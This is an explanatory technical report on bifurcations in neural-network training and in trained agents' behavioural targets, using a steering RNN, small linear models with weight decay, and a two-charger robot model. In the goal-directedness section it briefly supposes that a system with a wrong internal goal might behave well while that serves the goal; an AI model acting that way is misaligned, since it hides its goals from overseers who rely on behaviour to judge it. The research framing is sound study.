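# Bifurcations in the learning process and bifurcations in a trained agent's behaviour

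## Training and acting as two dynamical systems

A dynamical system is a set of quantities together with a rule for how they change over time. A machine-learning agent is part of two such systems. During training, an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs, until they settle on values that perform well. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the agent's internal activity and its surroundings change until they settle on some outcome, such as a robot reaching its charger. Each system usually changes smoothly when its conditions change slightly, but at certain critical values a tiny change makes it settle somewhere quite different. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation. Training and behaviour can each have bifurcations, and an abrupt change in one need not accompany an abrupt change in the other.

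Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, studied an agent simple enough to show both systems whole. It is a recurrent neural network, meaning that its units feed their activity back to one another, so that its output depends on past inputs as well as the present one. Its task is to bring a mass on a line to rest at a fixed point, the origin. At every step the mass's position q grows by its velocity v, and the velocity grows by the push u that the network applies:

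q′ = q + v,  v′ = v + u

The network receives the position and never the velocity. Its 100 units combine their previous activity h with the new position, and the push is a weighted sum of the result:

h′ = tanh(W h + m q′),  u′ = z · h′

W holds the strengths of the connections among the units, m those of the input connections, and z those of the output connections, for a total of 10,200 adjustable numbers.

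During training, each episode starts with the mass at a random position and velocity, each between −2 and 2, and lasts 50 steps. The loss, which training tries to lower, is the average squared distance of position and velocity from zero. After each batch of 100 episodes, the algorithm shifts the agent's 10,200 adjustable numbers slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. Training therefore moves a point through a space of 10,200 dimensions. The mass starts afresh in every episode, and its motion affects later training only through the loss.

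When the agent runs with the 10,200 numbers frozen, 102 other numbers change over time: the position, the velocity and the activities of the 100 units. If training went well, the mass comes to rest at the origin, and the network brings it back if something pushes it away.

### States, attractors and bifurcations

The state of a dynamical system is the list of numbers that, together with the rule, determines what happens next. For the running agent, this list has 102 numbers, which describe both the agent and its environment. Position and velocity alone are not enough, because the push also depends on the activity in the network.

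The other concepts are easier to see with a simpler controller, one that can sense the velocity and whose push is u = −k₁q − k₂v. Ger and Barak use the gains k₁ and k₂ to summarize what their networks do. If k₁ is 0.25, k₂ is 1 and the mass starts at rest at position 2, its successive positions are 2, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.625 and 0.375, and it keeps approaching the origin. The origin, at zero velocity, is an attractor, which is a state that the system approaches from all nearby starting points. (An attractor can also be a set of states, such as a cycle that the system repeats.) The starting points from which the system reaches an attractor make up its basin, which in this example is the whole space. Many systems have several attractors, each with its own basin, just as a hilly landscape has several valleys into which a ball might roll. A ball balanced exactly on a crest would also stay where it is,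 but the slightest disturbance would send it down one side or the other. This kind of resting state is called an unstable equilibrium, and it often lies on the border between two basins.

The gains k₁ and k₂ are control parameters, which stay fixed while the mass moves and determine which attractors exist. If k₁ stays at 0.25 and k₂ is lowered from 1, the mass overshoots and swings about the origin, and the size of the swing changes by a factor of √(1.25 − k₂) per step. The swing shrinks by about 2.5 per cent per step when k₂ is 0.3, and grows by about 2.5 per cent per step, without limit, when k₂ is 0.2. The origin stops being an attractor at the critical value k₂ = 0.25, though a mass placed there at rest would still remain.

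This is a bifurcation. Crawford (1991), in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, quotes the mathematician Vladimir Arnold, who uses the word broadly for any qualitative change in an object as the parameters it depends on change. For systems that move in time, the tutorial *Bifurcations* gives two examples, a change in the stability of an existing equilibrium or cycle, as with the mass, and the appearance of new ones. Lowering k₂ from 0.9 to 0.8 is not a bifurcation, because the mass still ends up at the origin, only more slowly.

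Attractors can also disappear. Most commonly, a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and vanish. The course text *Bifurcations in dynamical systems* calls this a limit point or saddle-node, and it is also called a fold. The simplest example is dx/ds = a − x². When a is positive, there is an attractor at x = √a and an unstable equilibrium at x = −√a, which marks the edge of the attractor's basin. The two equilibria approach each other as a falls, meet when a reaches zero, and no longer exist when a is negative. A system that had been resting at √a then moves to another state, possibly a distant one, even though a has hardly changed.

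### One set of numbers in two roles

The two systems can now stand side by side:

learning: dθ/dt = −∇L(θ; μ)

behaviour: dx/ds = f(x; θ, c)

In the first equation, θ is the full list of the agent's parameters, t is training time, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of L with respect to each parameter, and the minus sign makes θ move downhill. The training settings are μ, such as the length of an episode, the range of starting positions, or a penalty on forceful pushes (Ger and Barak's loss has a term for one, which they mostly set to zero). In the second equation, x is the joint state of agent and environment, s is time within an episode, and f is the rule of motion. The context c is whatever the environment or the input holds constant during a run, such as how heavy the mass is. The starting point belongs to x, so changing it leaves the basins as they are, whereas changing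 c may alter them.

Both equations are slight idealisations. Real training takes steps of finite size, each computed from a random batch of episodes, and the steering task also advances in discrete steps. The idealised form of training is called gradient flow. Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate −|∇L|², which is never positive, so the parameters cannot leave a point and later return to it, and they can settle only where the gradient is zero. These restrictions do not apply to f, so an agent and its environment can oscillate for ever or move chaotically.

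For an agent that learns by acting, the first equation contains the second, because the only way to find the loss of a given θ is to run the behaviour from many starting points and average the scores. Ger and Barak also trained networks open-loop, to imitate the outputs of a network that had already learned the task, on a stream of random inputs. In this setup the student's output never moves a mass, so f plays no part in the loss, and the student can get better at imitating while getting worse at control.

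The symbol θ is the state in the first equation and a control parameter, like k₂ above, in the second. This double role causes a lot of confusion about abrupt changes in learning. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, when they looked for bifurcations in a network of 81 units that stores patterns as attractors. If the 3,240 connection weights count as part of the state, the control parameters stay constant throughout training, and a system with constant control parameters has, strictly speaking, no bifurcations. If the weights count as parameters, they all change at once, together with the activity, and the usual methods do not apply.

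They solved this by using two separate time variables. They stopped the learning process at time t, froze the weights, switched off the training input and let the network run on a new clock t′. Training traces a single path through the space of weights, so t specifies the network's position on that path and becomes an ordinary control parameter for the frozen network. In one of their runs, the frozen network has a single attractor until t = 6.5, where that attractor loses its stability and two new ones replace it. Their learning rule strengthens connections between units that are active together and does not descend a loss, so the first equation above does not describe it. The argument about the double role still applies, because it requires only that weights change during learning and stay fixed in use.

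The phrase "a bifurcation during training" can mean two things. It can mean that the agent's behaviour gains or loses an attractor as training changes θ, which can happen within a single run. It can also mean a bifurcation in the learning process itself, which occurs when a change in the training settings μ creates, destroys or destabilises one of the places where θ can settle. This second kind cannot happen within a single run with constant settings, even if the loss falls suddenly.

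### What "goal" means here

We can discuss an agent's goals without assuming that it has wants or intentions by using a definition from Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the agent and its surroundings. Flint notes that the target set is called an attractor in dynamical systems theory.

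The steering network together with its mass is such a system. Flint's counterexample is billiard balls rolling on a table, which also come to rest, but in a different arrangement if somebody shifts one while it is moving. Training fits the definition too, as does Flint's first example, a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent and still gets the right answer if someone overwrites its estimate halfway through. "Goal" could therefore refer to the low-loss parameters that training converges to or to the place where the trained agent takes the mass. To keep these apart, this report uses "behavioural target" for an attractor of the second equation, which is the outcome that an agent with fixed parameters brings about and restores after disturbances.

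An agent can robustly pursue a target even when a very small change to θ would give it a different one. In another of Flint's examples, a robot moves a ball to the bottom of a valley. It can cope with shoves and barriers, but altering a few cells of its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Shoves change x, and the agent undoes them, but an edit to the memory changes θ, which nothing in the second equation restores.

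One objection is that the definition is far too broad. It would include a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution, and a black hole, which pulls in the matter around it. Flint accepts the black hole as an optimizing system and concedes that the definition does not yet capture agency. *Defining optimization*, a reference page in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), lists simple attractors among its hard cases and likewise counts them as optimizers, though it considers agents the more interesting class. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a related objection to a different definition, under which a system has a goal to the extent that pursuit of the goal predicts its actions. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it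 turns, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking the hole.

This seems right as an objection to the everyday word "goal", but it matters less for how the concept is used here, because we can easily check whether an attractor depends on the agent by seeing whether changing θ moves or removes it. The mouse's hole stays where it is whatever the mouse has learned. If the steering network's output is disconnected, however, a mass that has been knocked away drifts off at constant speed, so the origin is an attractor only because of what the network does. Attractors that no change in θ or c can affect have no bifurcations to study in any case.

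The check does not solve a harder problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raise, which is how to tell whether the mouse is aiming at this piece of cheese, at any cheese, or at no longer being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Whether an attractor exists is a narrower question, and it has a definite answer once someone has chosen the state and the context. But the observer still has to make those choices, and several descriptions of a target can fit equally well until the context changes in a way that separates them.

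A behavioural target also need not match anything the agent represents internally. In the steering network, the equations give zero push when position, velocity and activity are all zero, whatever the values of W, m and z. The origin is therefore an equilibrium for every setting of the parameters, so training only has to make it stable and need not store its location. In more complex agents, a mismatch between behaviour and internal goals could matter a good deal. For trained systems that themselves search among options, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the mesa-objective, which the system uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model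 Agents* that a system with the wrong internal goal might behave well for as long as doing so served that goal. A system might also have the right goal but fail for lack of ability.

Arghal and colleagues therefore studied an agent's internals as well as its behaviour. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a goal square, and trained separate classifiers to read the model's internal activity. The classifiers recovered a rough map showing the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. In mazes with a key that opened nothing, the model reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Final outcomes alone would not have revealed this attraction. For the same reason, a sudden switch in the target of an agent's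 behaviour is evidence about its internal goal, but does not establish what that goal is or whether it has changed.

### Three clocks

The split into two equations assumes that training is much slower than acting. For a network that learns continuously as it runs, Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, states that the learning rate must be far smaller than the inverse of the units' response time. The activity can then settle for the current weights before they change appreciably. In the steering task, part of the condition holds because the parameters change only between batches. The other part, that an episode is long enough to show where the behaviour is heading, is less certain, especially near a bifurcation. In the earlier controller with k₁ at 0.25, a swing shrinks only to 78 per cent of its size over a 50-step episode when k₂ is 0.26,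 and grows only to 128 per cent when k₂ is 0.24. After 1,000 steps, however, the first swing has almost died away, while the second is about 145 times its original size. In people, who adjust their movements while making them, the assumption that learning is slower than acting can fail altogether.

Where it does hold, there are three different senses in which something can happen "over time".

| Clock | What varies | What stays constant | In the steering task |
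|---|---|---|---|
| Time within an episode, s | The joint state x | θ and c | 50 steps during training, as many as one likes afterwards |
| Training time, t | The parameters θ | μ | One tick for each batch of 100 episodes |
| Variation across runs | The training settings μ | Each setting, for the length of its own run | For example, one run with 50-step episodes and the next with 60-step episodes |

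When a system's control parameters stay fixed, a sudden event such as a mass lurching when somebody hits it is not a bifurcation. Training can cause bifurcations in behaviour because it changes those parameters. In Vaidya's network, for example, activity is chaotic before training. Learning gradually strengthens a signal that the network feeds back to itself, until at a critical strength the chaos gives way to a steady state. For one choice of connection strength, this happens when the network's output, suitably scaled, reaches 0.2. This value is a property of the network's behaviour and does not depend on the learning rate, which only affects when training reaches it.

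The third clock is the order in which an experimenter arranges separate training runs with slightly different settings, rather than a physical time. A bifurcation of the learning process appears along this ordering when two runs with almost the same μ and the same initial parameters finish far apart because a place where θ settles in one no longer exists in the other. The second and third clocks merge when engineers change the settings partway through a run, for instance by lengthening the episodes as the agent improves. Then μ changes while θ does, and the learning process can have a bifurcation in the middle of training. For a trained agent, the counterpart of the third clock is a sweep of the context, in which θ stays fixed and c changes slightly from one episode to the next.

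## How the learning process changes abruptly

Researchers use the term "phase transition" for two events in training. One is a sudden improvement within a single run, when the loss stays almost level for a long time and then drops. The other is a sudden change in where training ends up as a setting varies, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. Only the second can be a bifurcation of the learning process. In Bayesian theory the term has a third meaning, a switch in which region of parameter space is most probable given the data. The term comes from the physics of matter near equilibrium, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a caution from Bahri and colleagues that it is a metaphor in deep learning, because training happens far from equilibrium. Two very small models, one with two weights and one with three, make the distinction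 between the two training events exact.

### A plateau and a drop with no bifurcation

Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and whose task is to reproduce the input. The product ab should be 1, so the loss is L = ½(1 − ab)². Under gradient flow the weights obey

da/dt = b(1 − ab),  db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived equations of this form for linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between their layers. There, a and b measure how strongly each of two layers carries one correlation between inputs and outputs. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

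du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

The time that u takes to get from u₀ to a later value is therefore

t = ½ ln[u(1 − u₀) / (u₀(1 − u))]

Suppose that u starts at 0.0001. It reaches 0.01 at t = 2.3, by which time the loss has fallen by only 2 per cent. It passes the half-way point at about t = 4.6, and takes about 2.2 time units to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value. On a plot, the loss looks flat at first and then drops abruptly. But u grows fastest relative to its size at the start, when it doubles every 0.35 time units. Five doublings of 0.0001 still make only 0.0032, too little to affect the loss noticeably.

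The plateau exists because training starts close to an equilibrium, the point where a and b are both zero. At that point, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The origin is therefore a saddle, with the loss rising along the line a = −b and falling along the line a = b. If training starts near the origin but off the line a = −b, it moves away from the origin, slowly at first.

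No bifurcation occurs during this run. The saddle at the origin and the curve of minima where ab = 1 are present throughout training. There is no critical starting value either. Dividing u₀ by 100 adds 2.3 to the wait and leaves the rise time at 2.2, so starting closer to the saddle can make the drop look arbitrarily sudden.

A network that has several correlations to learn can pass several saddles. For a correlation of strength s, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − u), so weaker correlations take longer to learn. If two correlations have strengths of 1 and ½ and the same starting value, they are half learned at times 4.6 and 8.5. Between those times, the network is near a saddle where it has learned the first correlation and hardly begun on the second. Saxe and colleagues found that such formulas closely matched simulations of linear networks that started from small random weights. A network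 with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly on the same task, though they expected this to depend on the problem.

This kind of learning is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain why training passes so many saddles. A wide network can compute whatever a narrower one computes, for instance by leaving some units at zero. The gradient in the wide network can also vanish where training would stop in the narrow one. A minimum for the narrow network is usually a saddle for the wide one, because the extra units can reduce the loss further. Zhang and colleagues apply this explanation to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. In each case training moves from solutions that need few units to solutions that need more, while the settings stay fixed.

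This picture has been proved more fully for some networks than for others. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) proved the first passage, from the origin to a saddle where every weight matrix has rank one, and conjectured the rest of the sequence. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) set out to describe all the saddles and jump times in a simplified architecture. For deeper networks in general, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) still listed a proof covering all of training as an open problem.

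Work from 2026 has made the first plateau more predictable. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, consider smooth nonlinear networks in which r of the layers start with weights of a small size ε. The length of the plateau is proportional to log(1/ε) if r is two, and to 1/ε^(r−2) if r is three or more. The other layers affect only the constants. A chain of three equal weights whose product starts at 0.0001 takes about 21 time units to get half way, compared with 4.6 for a chain of two with the same starting product, although the rise itself takes about 2 in both. For ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that one component dominates the deeper layers in the best direction out of the first saddle.

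The number of drops in the loss need not equal the number of things learned. Rawal and DeWeese show that a network with a single output starts learning several features of the target together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the first saddle. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed very large networks with a great many correlations to learn. In these networks, the individual steps merge into a smooth decline in the loss, even though the learned strength of each correlation still rises rapidly from near zero. The three authors also found that the weights align in direction with the data early on, during the plateau when the loss remains at its initial value, and that the loss falls later, when the weights have become large enough.

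### A fold caused by weight decay

To get a bifurcation, we need a setting to vary. Weight decay is a common one. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. With three weights in a chain and a penalty of strength λ, the loss is

L = ½(1 − G)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²),  where G = w₁w₂w₃

At an equilibrium the slope with respect to w₁ is zero, so λw₁ = (1 − G)w₂w₃. Multiplying both sides by w₁ gives λw₁² = G(1 − G). The same holds for w₂ and w₃, so at every equilibrium the three weights have the same size. Training also drives them towards this balance, since the difference between any two squared weights decays as e^(−2λt). We can take all three to be positive and write w for their common value, because flipping the signs of two weights changes nothing. Then either w is zero or

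λ = w(1 − w³)

The right-hand side is zero at w = 0, rises to a peak and returns to zero at w = 1. Its slope, 1 − 4w³, is zero when w³ = ¼, so the peak is at w ≈ 0.630, where λ ≈ 0.4725. Below this value of λ there are two non-zero equilibria, one on each side of the peak. They merge when λ reaches this value, and there are none above it. The product G, which is what the network has learned, is 0.25 just before the non-zero equilibria disappear and then drops to 0.

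The Hessian confirms that this is a fold. At a non-zero equilibrium, its eigenvalue for moving all three weights together is w(4w³ − 1), and the other two eigenvalues are both 2λ. The equilibrium with the larger w is therefore a minimum. The one with the smaller w is a saddle with one descending direction, and it lies on the boundary of the minimum's basin. As λ increases towards 0.4725, the minimum and the saddle converge, and the first eigenvalue goes to zero at both.

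The zero solution, at the origin, is a stable minimum for every positive λ. The prediction error depends on the three weights only through their product, so all its second derivatives vanish at the origin. The Hessian there comes from the penalty alone, and its three eigenvalues all equal λ. When w is small enough, the gain from a better prediction is of order w³, which cannot outweigh a penalty of order w².

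| Weight decay λ | G at the non-zero minimum | G at the saddle | Which minimum has the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.001 | Non-zero |
| 0.3 | 0.654 | 0.030 | Non-zero |
| 0.397 | 0.500 | 0.080 | Equal |
| 0.45 | 0.377 | 0.147 | Zero |
| 0.4725 | 0.250 | 0.250 | Zero (the non-zero minimum and the saddle merge) |

Suppose someone trains the network at λ = 0.1 and then raises λ slowly, letting training settle at each value. G declines smoothly from 0.896 to 0.25 and then collapses. If they lower λ again, G does not recover at 0.4725, 0.3 or 0.1, because the weights are now in the basin of the origin, which remains a minimum as λ falls. Physicists call this dependence on the direction from which a setting was reached hysteresis. In most textbook cases, a second fold brings the system back at some lower value, but here, under gradient flow, G does not recover while λ is positive.

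At the fold, the weights collapse and the network loses everything it had learned. The prediction error rises from 0.28 to 0.5, but the full training loss falls from 0.5625 to 0.5, as it must under gradient flow. A plot of the full loss alone would show an improvement.

Changing the mix of training data can have the same effect. Suppose a fraction p of the examples require the network to reproduce its input, and the rest require an output of zero. If the inputs are alike in both groups and have a variance of 1, the prediction error becomes ½(p − G)² plus a constant, and the fold moves to λ = 0.4725 × p^(4/3). With λ fixed at 0.3, the learned solution disappears once p falls below about 0.71, and restoring the old mix does not bring it back.

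An abrupt difference between two runs does not by itself establish a bifurcation. If the three weights start at 0.0464 each, so that G is again 0.0001, training with λ = 0.046 ends with G at about 0.95, while training with λ = 0.047 ends with G at zero. Both minima exist at both settings, but the boundary between their basins, which lies close to w = λ when λ is small, has moved past the starting point. One can distinguish this from a fold by starting a run from the trained weights, which stay where they are at λ = 0.047 but collapse when λ is above 0.4725.

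### How general the fold is

Whether these models have a bifurcation, and of what kind, depends on their depth. A single weight with the same penalty settles at w = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly for all λ. With two weights, the product settles at 1 − λ until it reaches zero at λ = 1, and it stays at zero for larger λ. This is a bifurcation, since the origin changes from a saddle to a minimum, but the product doesn't jump and there is no hysteresis. A fold occurs only with three or more weights in the chain.

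Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved a version of this pattern for linear networks of any width. They found no transition without a hidden layer, a continuous one with one hidden layer, and a discontinuous one with two or more. Their definition of a phase transition differs from the one used here, because they place it at the setting where some derivative of the lowest available loss jumps. In the three-weight model, this happens at λ ≈ 0.397, where the two minima have equal loss and the best solution changes. Gradient flow keeps following the solution it has until the fold at 0.4725 removes it. Ziyin and Ueda knew that training can get trapped in this way. Over a wide range of penalties, networks with two hidden layers that started with small weights (a standard deviation of 0.01) often ended at different solutions from networks that started with larger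 ones (0.3).

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the analysis to networks with many inputs and outputs. If the data meet an alignment condition, each correlation behaves like a separate copy of the small model, with its own fold. For three layers of weights and correlations of strength 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, their formula gives folds at about 0.44, 0.21 and 0.09. Raising the penalty therefore removes the learned correlations one at a time, weakest first. They also connect these folds with saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In a network with two or more hidden layers, even a small penalty turns some of the saddles where training would otherwise only pause into local minima, where it stops permanently. The origin of the three-weight model is the simplest example.

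This assumes that training has no noise. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise can push the weights out of a shallow minimum. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on a linear network with 170 parameters and two correlations to learn, of strength 0.9 and 0.8. The error jumped at penalties of 0.42 and 0.36, close to the 0.41 and 0.35 that the formula gives. They then trained networks at penalties high enough to destroy one or both correlations, lowered the penalty and kept training. Networks with fresh random weights learned both correlations in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). Those that had lost one took about 5,500 epochs to regain it, and those that had lost both took more than 10,000. The escape time also grew exponentially as the learning rate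 fell, as expected if noise had to carry the weights over a barrier.

Ersoy and Wiesner propose this as an explanation of grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after its training error has levelled off. The experiment shows that trapping can produce such a delay. It is weaker evidence that trapping is the usual cause, because the networks showed long delays only after the experimenters had put them in the trap, and the randomly initialised ones were hardly delayed at all. The reported settings are also inconsistent. The text gives the penalty during the waiting period as 0.32, but a caption gives it as 0.03. By the formula of Ladewig and colleagues, regaining the weaker correlation at 0.32 would raise the full loss, so the claim that the networks were escaping to the best solution holds only with the lower figure or some other correction.

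For nonlinear networks the evidence is mostly experimental. Ziyin and Ueda saw the same difference between one and two hidden layers in networks with tanh units, but they do not expect their theory to cover ReLU units, which are not differentiable at zero. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found several transitions as they varied weight decay in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Ladewig and colleagues found that the effective rank of the weight matrices in similar digit classifiers jumped at the transitions. At penalties below about 0.02, however, the sudden onsets disappeared and the linear account no longer fitted. They also note that cautious weight decay, a recent variant, would not produce these folds because it leaves the equilibria where they would be without a penalty.

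A single loss curve can sometimes show whether a network has passed a saddle or crossed a barrier. Ziyin and Ueda started networks at the origin and added random noise to their training. With one hidden layer, where the origin is a saddle, the loss only went down. With more hidden layers, where the origin is a minimum, the loss rose slowly as the weights climbed out and then fell steeply. But a long plateau can also occur when the run's settings are just past a fold. If the three-weight model starts from a trained solution and λ is 0.4735, slightly above the critical value, the weights stay near where the minimum used to be for about 100 time units before they collapse. Sweeping the setting in both directions is a more dependable test, and it applies equally to preference training of language models.

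### Why gradient flow cannot oscillate

In the steering task, lowering the gain k₂ below 0.25 made the mass swing about the origin more and more widely. Gradient flow cannot become unstable in this way. Close to an equilibrium, a small deviation δ of the parameters obeys

dδ/dt = −Hδ

where H is the Hessian. Its entry for parameters i and j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to both, and the order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. Along each eigenvector, the deviation therefore grows or shrinks exponentially, and an oscillation would require a pair of complex eigenvalues. An individual weight can still rise and then fall, as fast and slow components die away at different rates, but it cannot keep swinging.

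This rules out Hopf bifurcations, in which a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses into instability and the system starts to oscillate. Under gradient flow, an equilibrium can lose stability only when a real eigenvalue of H passes through zero, so the landscape goes flat in some direction, as it does at the fold and at λ = 1 in the two-weight model. Cycles far from equilibrium are also impossible because the loss falls steadily, unless the settings change during training.

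Real training methods break these rules in several ways, most simply by taking steps of finite size. If the curvature in some direction is h and the learning rate is η, each step multiplies the deviation from the minimum by 1 − ηh. When ηh exceeds 2, the parameters overshoot the minimum by more each time. In the two-weight model without a penalty, all points with ab = 1 have zero loss, but the curvature across this valley is a² + b², which varies from point to point. The minimum at a = b = 1 is stable for learning rates below 1, while the one at a = 4, b = ¼ is stable only below about 0.12. The learning rate is therefore a control parameter, and changing it can cause bifurcations that gradient flow does not have. Martin and colleagues point out that linear networks trained with finite steps can oscillate or reach the "edge of stability", where the curvature hovers around 2/η.

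Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, so the parameters can overshoot a minimum and come back, and the loss can rise for a while. The popular optimiser Adam combines momentum with a running average of the size of recent gradients. In both methods, the state of the learning process includes these stored quantities as well as the parameters, so the symmetry argument no longer applies to the full system.

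The symmetry also fails when there is no single loss to descend, as when two networks train against each other. If one player adjusts x to lower the product xy and another adjusts y to raise it, then dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. x² + y² stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium forever and never reach it.

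## How a trained agent's targets appear, shift and vanish

In a trained agent, the parameters θ and the context c together determine which behavioural targets exist. A model with one state variable shows how:

dx/ds = h + x − x³

Picture a robot on a straight track with a charger on each side of the midpoint, and let x be its position. The number h is a constant bias towards the right, which stays fixed for the length of a run and has two ingredients:

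h = b(θ) + c

The bias b comes from the weights, and the bias c comes from the context, such as a tilt in the track. In a real agent, the terms x and −x³ would also depend on the weights, but one varying quantity is enough here.

When h is zero, the robot can rest at x = −1, 0 or 1. A small displacement from one of these points grows or shrinks at the rate 1 − 3x². The rate is −2 at x = −1 and x = 1, so the robot returns to either point after a small nudge. At x = 0 the rate is +1, so any nudge sends the robot away. The robot therefore has two behavioural targets, −1 and 1, and the point x = 0 separates their basins.

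For other values of h, the resting places satisfy h = x³ − x. This curve turns at x = −0.577, where h = 0.385, and at x = 0.577, where h = −0.385 (exactly, h = ±2/(3√3)). There are three resting places when h is between these two values and only one when h is outside them.

| h | Left target | Basin boundary | Right target | Recovery rate at the left target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
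| 0.2 | −0.879 | −0.209 | 1.088 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | −0.787 | −0.339 | 1.125 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | −0.630 | −0.523 | 1.153 | 0.19 |
| 0.39 | None | None | 1.156 | None |

As h rises, the left target and the basin boundary approach each other. When h reaches 0.385, they meet at −0.577 and both disappear in a fold bifurcation. A robot resting at the left target then travels to the only remaining target, so its final position jumps from about −0.58 to 1.15. By symmetry, the right target vanishes at h = −0.385.

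The left target weakens well before it vanishes. At h = 0, only a push of more than 1 unit can dislodge the robot, but at h = 0.38 a push of 0.11 is enough. The robot can also move slowly after the fold. It takes about 4 time units to get from −0.577 to 1 at h = 0.5, and about 18 at h = 0.39. At h = 0.39 it moves only 0.07 in the first 10 time units, so someone who stopped watching then might conclude that the left target still existed.

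### What counts as an abrupt goal change

An abrupt goal change is a switch to a different behavioural target over a very small change in training time, training settings or context. The disappearance of the left target at h = 0.385 is an abrupt goal change for a robot that was at the left charger, but it hardly affects a robot at the right charger. The left target's drift from −1 to −0.787 is not abrupt, because a small step in h moves the target only a little.

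An agent can also reach a different target because it starts in a different basin. At h = 0, a robot released at −0.1 goes left and one released at 0.1 goes right. Both have the same weights, context and pair of targets, so this is not a goal change. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, found this kind of dependence on the starting point in a simulated humanoid with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They used a neural network to compress its 67 state variables into two, divided the resulting plane into cells and worked out which cells lead to which. The map had two attractors, one desired and one undesired, each with its own basin, and a strip between the basins where the outcome was undecided.

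A borderline case arises when a small change in h moves the basin boundary past the robot's usual starting point. A robot that always starts at −0.1 ends up near −0.95 when h is just below 0.099 and near 1.05 when h is just above it. By the definition above, this robot's goal changes abruptly, although neither target has appeared or disappeared and there is no bifurcation. Starting the robot at the old target, as in the weight-decay example, distinguishes this case from a fold. The robot stays there at h = 0.1 but leaves at h = 0.39.

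So far h has been constant throughout a run. A brief change in h can leave the robot in a new place without leaving any trace in the weights or the context. Suppose the robot rests at −1 with h = 0, and h then rises briefly to 1. If the pulse lasts 1.3 time units, the robot falls just short of the midpoint and returns to −1, but if it lasts 1.4, the robot passes the midpoint and goes on to the other charger. Networks can use this effect as a memory. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-bit memory whose output has to show the sign of the latest input pulse, and in which a large enough pulse carries the state over a saddle to the other attractor. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) studies the corresponding deadlines in ecology, by which a harmful change in conditions must be reversed to avoid tipping.

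The speed of a change can matter as well as its size. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three causes of sudden shifts in climate models: the loss of an attractor, noise that knocks the system out of a basin, and a change in conditions that is too fast for the system to follow. The robot can show the last of these if both chargers slide to the right at a steady speed r. Its position y relative to the point midway between them then obeys

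dy/ds = −r + y − y³

which is the original equation with h = −r. A robot at the leading charger keeps up, with a growing lag, as long as r is below 0.385. At higher speeds it drops back and ends up trailing the rear charger. Yet if the chargers stopped at any moment, the track would have both of its targets.

### The same jump from weights or from context

Because h is the sum of b and c, a change in either can push h past the critical value. If the context stays at c = 0 while training raises b from 0.38 to 0.39, the left target vanishes because the weights changed. The robot makes the same jump if training has finished with b at 0.30 and the tilt of the track, c, then changes from 0.08 to 0.09. In this second case, its goal changes abruptly even though its weights stay fixed.

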